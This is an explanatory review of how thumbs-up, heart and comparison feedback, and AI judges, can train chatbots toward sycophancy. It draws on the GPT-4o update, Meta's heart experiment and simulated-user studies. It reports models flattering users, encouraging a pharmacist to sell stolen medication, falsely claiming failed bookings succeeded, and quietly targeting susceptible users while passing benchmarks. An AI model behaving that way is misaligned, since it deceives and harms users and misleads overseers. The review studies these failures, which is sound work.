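The conjecture matters for yes/no feedback because the person who clicks a thumbs-up button is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. In the formula's terms, an author who believes the false claim is likely to give the agreeing answer an undeserved yes and the correction an undeserved no. Both errors push towards sycophancy, even if the author has no general habit of saying yes. If models trained on thumbs-up/down ratings turned out more sycophantic than models trained on paid raters' comparisons, the cause could be the yes/no format or authors judging replies to their own beliefs.

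The available evidence is indirect and mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on mistaken moral claims, users of the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries for another dataset disfavoured it by 2.3 points. The two groups also saw different prompts and had different instructions, so the contrast may not be due to who wrote the prompts. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute liked the agreeing reply at least as much as people who discussed their own. In a direct test, the people who wrote the prompts and outsiders would rate the same answers, using the same yes/no question.

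## What happened when models were trained on yes/no user feedback?

Formulas can show when undeserved approval would reward flattery, but not whether it has done so. OpenAI and Meta have each described what happened when they trained chatbots on user feedback, with OpenAI using thumbs up and down and Meta using heart reactions. Researchers have also trained small models on simulated users, which let them push the training much further than a company would with the public.

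### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in a year, often by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how the model learned from user feedback, used its memory of earlier chats and drew on recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

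Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

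The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

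Users began complaining at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### How much did the thumbs contribute?

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

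An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the honest reply still leads by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05. If better memory then lets the model tailor its flattery to each user, the thumbs reward might score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. The honest reply's lead becomes 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01, so the two changes together make training favour flattery, though neither would have done so alone.

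Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from OpenAI's teams, who examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Their view counts for a lot because they could see the training data. But neither account mentions retraining HH without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed to the problem.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, complicates this account. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward only with HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so GG may have learned from thumbs too, in some other form.

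Sycophancy can also enter a model before anybody judges its answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. After learning from written example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from pairs of better and worse answers rather than from thumbs. The results therefore can't establish what thumbs did to GPT-4o, but they make it plausible that the thumbs reward strengthened an existing tendency.

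OpenAI relied on user approval again when it chose which candidate to release. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Choosing the best-liked version favours whatever users like, even if no thumbs ratings were used in training. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, since a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on a test that counted them.

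### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In April 2025, OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but gave no details. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

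Counting returning users does not avoid the problem, though. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that had taken their side. OpenAI had the same problem after August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

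On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. But OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly whether, or how, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still affect the reward.

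### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment provides better evidence about causes, because it compared models that differed only in how much users' reactions counted. Han and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and the chatbot was trained on that answer. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

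Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to people coming back. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

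| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. Hearts are so rare that, even after a million prompts, the true increase for the moderate version could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. For the aggressive version, the range is 19% to 37%.

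Helpfulness fell modestly, from 1.53 in the baseline to 1.28 in the aggressive version. If the scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons against the aggressive version's. Some of this loss may have come from dilution, because helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the baseline but only 54% in the aggressive version. OpenAI described a similar dilution of its own primary reward. Safety violations also increased, although they were no higher in the aggressive version than in the moderate one.

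The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while reply length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also ended conversations that nobody wanted to end, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

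Replies containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, which explains why the model learned to use the word more often. But these farewells can account for only a small part of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million than the baseline. If each of those replies was 0.1 percentage points more likely to receive a heart, they added about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

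Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety, but not sycophancy. A cheerful goodbye doesn't endorse a false belief, but there is some reason to expect warmth and sycophancy to go together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. Meta's heart reward would have done little to prevent such errors, because Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. They considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

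### When silence counts as a no

Meta counted every reply without a heart as a no in its training data, so the reward model learned to give lower scores to useful kinds of replies that rarely get hearts.

Refusals are the clearest example. Few people send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when it is right to refuse, and the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this barely helped, so they left the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model may also have penalised follow-up questions, since people naturally answer a question rather than sending a heart.

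This distortion would exist even if nobody had a habit of saying yes. Meta's engineers created a surplus of yes labels themselves when they raised the share of hearts in the training data, which multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111. Like a uniform yes-bias, this didn't change the ranking of the replies, and only the ranking matters when a reward model picks the best of four answers.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

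Both companies stopped when users reported a problem or measurements showed one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models until user satisfaction stopped rising. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels with KTO, which learns directly from yes/no labels, and repeated the cycle with the new model.

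The models were trained in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or drinking, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and asked for advice. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

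Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was "a clever one". The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When giving advice, the model left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and on political questions it agreed with even the most extreme views.

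It is unrealistic to assume that every user in the therapy setting wants such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed in users who gave harmful advice low ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to those users and to behave properly with everyone else. It recognised the 2% from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

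In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, but the model still learned that users who liked red would reward harmful encouragement. When the opening messages were identical, the model could only identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

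This kind of targeting is hard to notice from outside. If 2% of users get harmful replies, the average over all users hardly changes, and the model trained on this mixture scored the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI plans to add before each release would probably have caught HH, which flattered people quite openly, but they might miss a model that flattered only a few susceptible users.

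### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have been falsely reassured.

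The second safeguard was an AI judge that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a different kind of dishonesty. Instead of claiming that bookings had succeeded, the assistant began to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge missed much of this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that remained.

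### What simulated users can and cannot show

Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. The researchers also acknowledge that some details were unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, unlike those in the experiments, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful option then had a good experience, which raised their ratings of the chatbot.

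The experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, even if the model initially behaved safely. The same result appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In early trials, training models only to imitate the best-rated conversations led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably, so the thumbs-down ratings were not essential.

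Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to persuade people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. Later evidence from ordinary chatbot use includes the GPT-4o update and the thumbs ratings Claude's users gave to worrying conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is far below 2%, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the susceptible group shrank. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT learned to single out such users.

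### Would a yes-bias have produced the same results?

OpenAI, Meta, and Williams and colleagues did not measure acquiescence. A uniform yes-bias could not have mattered in the simulation, because the researchers labelled equal shares of conversations thumbs up and thumbs down. A simulated user who added two points to every rating would have produced the same labels. The therapy and political settings instead rewarded a preference for agreement, while the booking setting rewarded something closer to deference, since users approved of a false claim they couldn't check.

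A general habit of clicking thumbs-up would have raised the approval of every candidate in the GPT-4o A/B tests, so it can't explain why the candidate called HH did better than the others. It also can't explain why people came back to HH more often, since returning to a chatbot does not involve answering a question.

Users who were unsure about a reply may have been more likely to rate it positively when it was friendly. In OpenAI's data, this response-dependent yes-bias would look the same as a preference for agreement, but there is more evidence for the preference, including the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Neither explanation fits Meta's hearts especially well, because many of them marked the end of a conversation and the model learned to end conversations.

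The public reaction to HH is also more consistent with users enjoying praise than with users approving of everything. People who habitually say yes would have kept approving, while people who enjoy praise may tire of it within days. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests something similar. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

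## Do comparisons or AI judges avoid the problem?

Pairwise comparisons and AI judges are two common alternatives to yes/no labels from people. Comparisons remove almost all of a uniform yes-bias, but not deference or the preference for agreement. AI judges often approve answers they should reject, and their instructions can make them reward agreement even if they don't lean towards yes.

### What cancels in a comparison

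When the question is "Which answer is better?", a habitual yes-sayer has nothing to say yes to. The habit also drops out if people silently rate both answers and pick the one they rated higher. Suppose that a generous rater adds the same amount c to every score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B is then

σ((s_A + c) − (s_B + c)) = σ(s_A − s_B),

which is the same as for a strict rater.

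Comparing two answers does not cancel a rater's bias toward one of them. Suppose careful raters would choose a correction over an agreeing answer 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If other raters add a full point to the agreeing answer because it takes the user's side, the gap becomes −0.15 and they choose the correction only 46% of the time. Deference doesn't cancel either, since a rater who can't check the facts may pick whichever answer sounds more convincing. People who say yes when in doubt will still be in doubt when comparing two answers, and may decide by tone or length instead.

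The order of the answers can also bias comparisons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this in AI judges. One of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and a small model changed 32%. Showing the answers in random order makes this bias fairly harmless. If a share b of raters always pick the first answer, and the rest prefer A with probability P, A wins with probability b/2 + (1 − b)P. With b at 15%, a 70% preference shrinks to 67%, but the bias can't change which answer wins more often.

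Comparisons don't record how much a rater approves of either answer. If both answers flatter the user, one of them still wins, whereas yes/no labels could reject both.

### What early comparison data rewarded

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then estimated how much weight α each feature carried in people's choices:

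chance that A wins = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Every feature is a difference between the two replies. The equation has no term for approval in general, so a rater's tendency to say yes cannot produce the result.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply won, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No feature had a large effect. The most influential ones raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, other things being equal. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances, so the two features favor different replies when the user is wrong.

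The belief feature is broader than sycophancy, because GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A reply that respects a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe would count, and so would one that confirms a true belief. The analysis can't separate these from replies that confirm a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment isolates mistakes by using 266 misconceptions. Besides asking crowd workers, they tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% must therefore come from the bare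 correction's lack of explanation rather than from a bias toward agreement.

The effects on behaviour were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes.

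### Agreement with right and wrong claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries in which annotators chose among four replies. A language model picked out conversations in which the user made a claim, judged whether the claim was valid, and scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

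| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

The gaps look small because many pairs of replies tied on agreeableness. When one reply was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

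The gaps also depend on whether the user was right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring replies that agree with valid claims is not a flaw. The worrying result is that Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But when users made an invalid claim and invited criticism, the more agreeable reply did slightly worse, by 3.5 points. The problem also appears in part of the Community Alignment data, where American annotators favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, although this figure rests on only about 125 choices.

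Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters broadly prefer flattery. They suggest that people reward agreement mostly where it is appropriate, but a model trained on their choices learns that agreement is rewarded in general. If so, feedback from honest, sensible raters could still produce a sycophantic model.

Their strictest measure, whether a reply went along with a claim it should have challenged, seems to support the doubt. Preferred replies did this more often than rejected ones by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred replies were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of being wrongly corrected.

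However, these gaps are small largely because 80% to 87% of the pairs did not differ on this measure. When only one of the two replies wrongly went along with the user, people chose that reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Training can amplify even a modest preference. A 58% chance of being chosen corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. If nothing else distinguished the replies, the training formula with β = 5 would turn a model that wrongly agrees half the time into one that does so about 83% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons, so the size of the real effect is unknown. However, public reward models trained on comparisons do favour agreement on a sizeable minority of factual prompts.

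The results also depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as agreement. Grading with two other models gave gaps in the same direction for all three datasets. But for individual pairs of replies, any two graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that they tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

### Which way do language models lean?

AI judges are cheaper than people and don't get bored, but they could share people's tendency to say yes. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 176 survey questions, each asked once neutrally and once in a way that invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that..."). Unlike people, the models did not consistently shift towards yes. Models trained with human feedback also reacted less to such changes in wording than the base models they came from.

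Daniel Braun objected in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that a yes or no answer to "Wouldn't you agree" is often unclear. Braun asked five models nearly 38,000 question variations, mostly about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", while the others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models answered no to "Is this clause valid?" 31% to 203% more often than they chose "void". Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

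The conclusion is weaker for the "disagree" wording. Braun compared the number of noes with how often models had chosen "void", but a no to this question means that the clause is valid. If "agree" and "disagree" are instead treated as a reverse-keyed pair, the usual survey measure, most of these models answered yes too often, although they may have misinterpreted the word "disagree". For example, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answered yes to the "agree" wording on 38% of the English questions but no to the "disagree" wording on only 8%, a 30-point gap in favour of yes. Three of the other models show gaps of 20 to 28 points in the same direction, and only GPT-4o is close to zero.

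More recent results suggest that models don't all lean toward the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on whether one statement follows from another, for instance whether "probably coming" implies "might come". The bias score was accuracy on questions where yes was correct minus accuracy on questions where no was correct, so a model that always says yes scores +1 and one that always says no scores −1. Scores ranged from +0.84 to −0.66. Even two models from the same company leaned in opposite directions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25.

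The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which may have made the models rely more on habit. Still, developers can't assume that an AI judge is neutral or that switching judges will leave the bias unchanged.

### Judges that pass wrong answers

A model that is biased towards yes or no when answering logic puzzles may not have the same bias when judging somebody else's answer. AI judges more often approve a bad answer than reject a good one.

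*Judging the Judges* (2024) gives an early estimate of this bias in AI judges, using nearly the same model that economists use for yea-sayers. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability P₊. For most judges, P₊ was well above one half, with 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The judge therefore marks a wrong answer "correct" with probability (1 − P_c) × P₊, which is 9% for GPT-4 and 34% for Llama 2.

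*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates on a harder task. Fourteen language models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper calls this an "agreeableness bias".

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right 91% of the time, while a judge that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. A majority vote among the 14 judges did not help. It rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback, since the judges tended to miss the same errors.

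Training on such verdicts could still move the model toward good answers, since they are more likely than bad ones to get a yes. The gap, J, is about 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. But learning would be slow. If a GRPO group contains four good and four bad answers, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge passes all eight about 27% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that group, because every answer gets the same reward.

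Newer AI judges still wrongly accept work more often than they wrongly reject it. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. They wrongly accepted an attempt about three times as often as they wrongly rejected one, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the best three models' errors. These ratios depend partly on how many wrong answers a test contains, so they don't precisely measure a lean towards yes.

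An experiment with the judge's prompt avoids that difficulty. Developers often include a few example verdicts in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of acceptances and rejections in these examples and compared the judge with human raters on the same answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the humans did. An equally strong skew towards rejections had almost no effect. This asymmetry seems to be better evidence of a yes-bias than the error counts, because a judge that was only imitating its examples should also have accepted fewer answers when most of them were rejections.

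Judges do far better when they are given the right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the official solutions provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. On items where at least 90% but not all of the verdicts agreed, every error by three OpenAI models was a wrong rejection, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. A Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured a familiar style. Longer, more detailed instructions made the judges stricter, reducing the share of errors that were wrong acceptances from 81% to 52%.

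The contrast with the students' programs suggests that many undeserved passes come from the difficulty of checking, which in people would be called deference. None of these studies used reverse keying, so they can't show how many come from acquiescence.

### Rewarding agreement without a yes-bias

None of these errors involve a user's opinion, so they don't show that AI judges reward flattery. Conversely, a model with no lean towards yes can still side with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, separated the two tendencies in 106 models, using 20 personal decisions such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. One version asked about each option in turn ("Is Luna the better choice?"). In the other, the user first announced a decision ("I've settled on Luna"). A constant habit of saying yes raises agreement equally in both versions, so subtracting one agreement rate from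 the other removes its effect. The announcement raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Those models were answering users rather than scoring answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when an AI judge's instructions favour agreement. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but Claude wrote in the supportiveness rubric that the judge should penalise replies that "challenge the user's position", and in the social harmony rubric it praised replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

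Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite. The researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the 40 rubrics, and tested the copies on the same 3,328 messages. Models trained with the rubrics that stressed the values wrongly agreed with the user in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference rose from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

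A generous judge could not have caused this. GRPO turns each score into

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a judge gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 points, the results are −1.2, 0 and 1.2. A judge that adds 2 points to every score produces the same results, unless the scores reach the top of the scale. Uniform leniency therefore cancels out here, as it does in a comparison. The rubrics changed the model only because they affected which answers scored higher than others.

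The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. They also used only one small model. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, stressing some of them, such as self-expression, increased wrongful agreement, while stressing others, such as realistic expectations, reduced it.

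## Which changes to the question could reduce undeserved approval?

Developers can change the question rather than replace yes/no feedback with comparisons or AI judges. Survey researchers and economists have tested many such changes on their own questionnaires, but no known experiment has applied them to ratings of chatbot answers and then measured sycophancy. How much each could help depends on whether the undeserved approval comes from acquiescence, deference or a preference for agreement.

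### Asking about mistakes as well as merits

With reverse keying, half the raters see "Is this answer accurate?" and the other half see "Does this answer contain a factual mistake?" A yes to the first question or a no to the second counts as approval.

In the earlier example, 70% of careful raters would approve of a correction, and 50% would approve of a reply that agrees with the user's false belief. Suppose that 10% of the raters who see the correction, and 50% of those who see the agreeing reply, say yes to whatever the form asks.

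| | Correction | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approval when the form asks about accuracy | 73% | 75% |
| Approval when the form asks about mistakes | 63% | 25% |
| Average | 68% | 50% |

With the accuracy question alone, the agreeing reply leads by 2 points. When the developer averages the two versions, the correction leads by 18.

Averaging the two wordings works only if the extra yeses come from acquiescence. If they come from deference or a preference for agreement, approval of the agreeing reply will be about 75% under both wordings, and averaging won't change it. Asking both ways therefore also helps a developer identify the cause.

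Averaging leaves some distortion because habitual yes-sayers end up split evenly between approval and disapproval, which pulls approval rates towards 50%. If half the raters acquiesce, an answer that 20% of careful raters would approve of gets 35% approval. It would rank above an answer that 30% of careful raters would approve of and that gets no acquiescent ratings.

The two questions also need to be opposites. "Was this answer helpful?" and "Did this answer contain a problem?" are not, because a helpful answer can contain a small problem. A user who says yes to both may be right, and the developer would mistake that for acquiescence. Questions about factual accuracy are easier to reverse.

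Attitude researchers use a similar remedy, the balanced scale, which mixes statements that express an attitude with statements that reject it. Based on 160 tests, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that acquiescence can distort the measured link between two attitudes and even reverse its direction. But the estimates also depended on the scale and statistical model used, so balancing the wording doesn't guarantee the right answer.

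The main difficulty is getting enough raters for both versions. An ordinary user sees one version of the form for one reply, so a company could estimate the bias only for whole groups of replies, such as corrections. A thumbs-up icon has no wording to reverse, so the company would have to replace it with a question.

### Choosing between two statements

The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, now avoids asking people to agree with a single claim about a disputed fact. In 2020, it asked which of two opposed statements was more likely to be true, for example that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election or that it had not, so neither choice was a yes. Hill and Roberts consider this better than the format of many existing surveys.

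A feedback form could offer two options, "The factual claims in this answer are correct" and "At least one factual claim in this answer is wrong". This still produces a yes/no label on one answer, so methods that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could use it.

The order of the statements should be random, because some people choose whatever comes first. The 2020 survey kept the order fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it varied the order of the options in a follow-up question about confidence. Among people who had said that most scientific evidence shows childhood vaccines cause autism, 10% were "extremely" confident when the list began with "not at all", and 15% were when it began with "extremely". Across twelve such statements, putting "extremely" first raised the share who chose it by 0 to 8 percentage points.

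Longer lists of options can create new problems. When Hill and Roberts asked about Barack Obama's health care law, some people endorsed the rumour that it set up "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. In a multiple-choice version, about 20% of them chose a different false claim, that the law had nationalised health care. They may have chosen the option that best expressed their dislike of the law. A user annoyed by a correction might likewise tick "inaccurate" because it is the harshest complaint on the list.

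Choosing between statements takes slightly longer than clicking yes. Like reverse keying, it treats only acquiescence.

### Asking for the quality itself

An item-specific question replaces "This answer is accurate. Do you agree?" with "How accurate is this answer?" and options from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate". It also avoids ambiguous disagreement, such as when a rater disagrees that an answer is "fairly detailed" and may mean that it is too short or too long.

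The main evidence for this format comes from Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They used European Social Survey experiments in which the same people answered different versions of a question about an hour apart. From the answers, they estimated each question's quality, meaning the share of variation in answers that reflects people's opinions rather than random error or habits in using the scale.

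People in 14 countries said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. The item-specific version, with options from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", had an average quality of 0.74. When people instead had to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" do this, quality was 0.37, and with "rarely" it was 0.20. The results were similar for a question about whether family doctors treat patients as equals.

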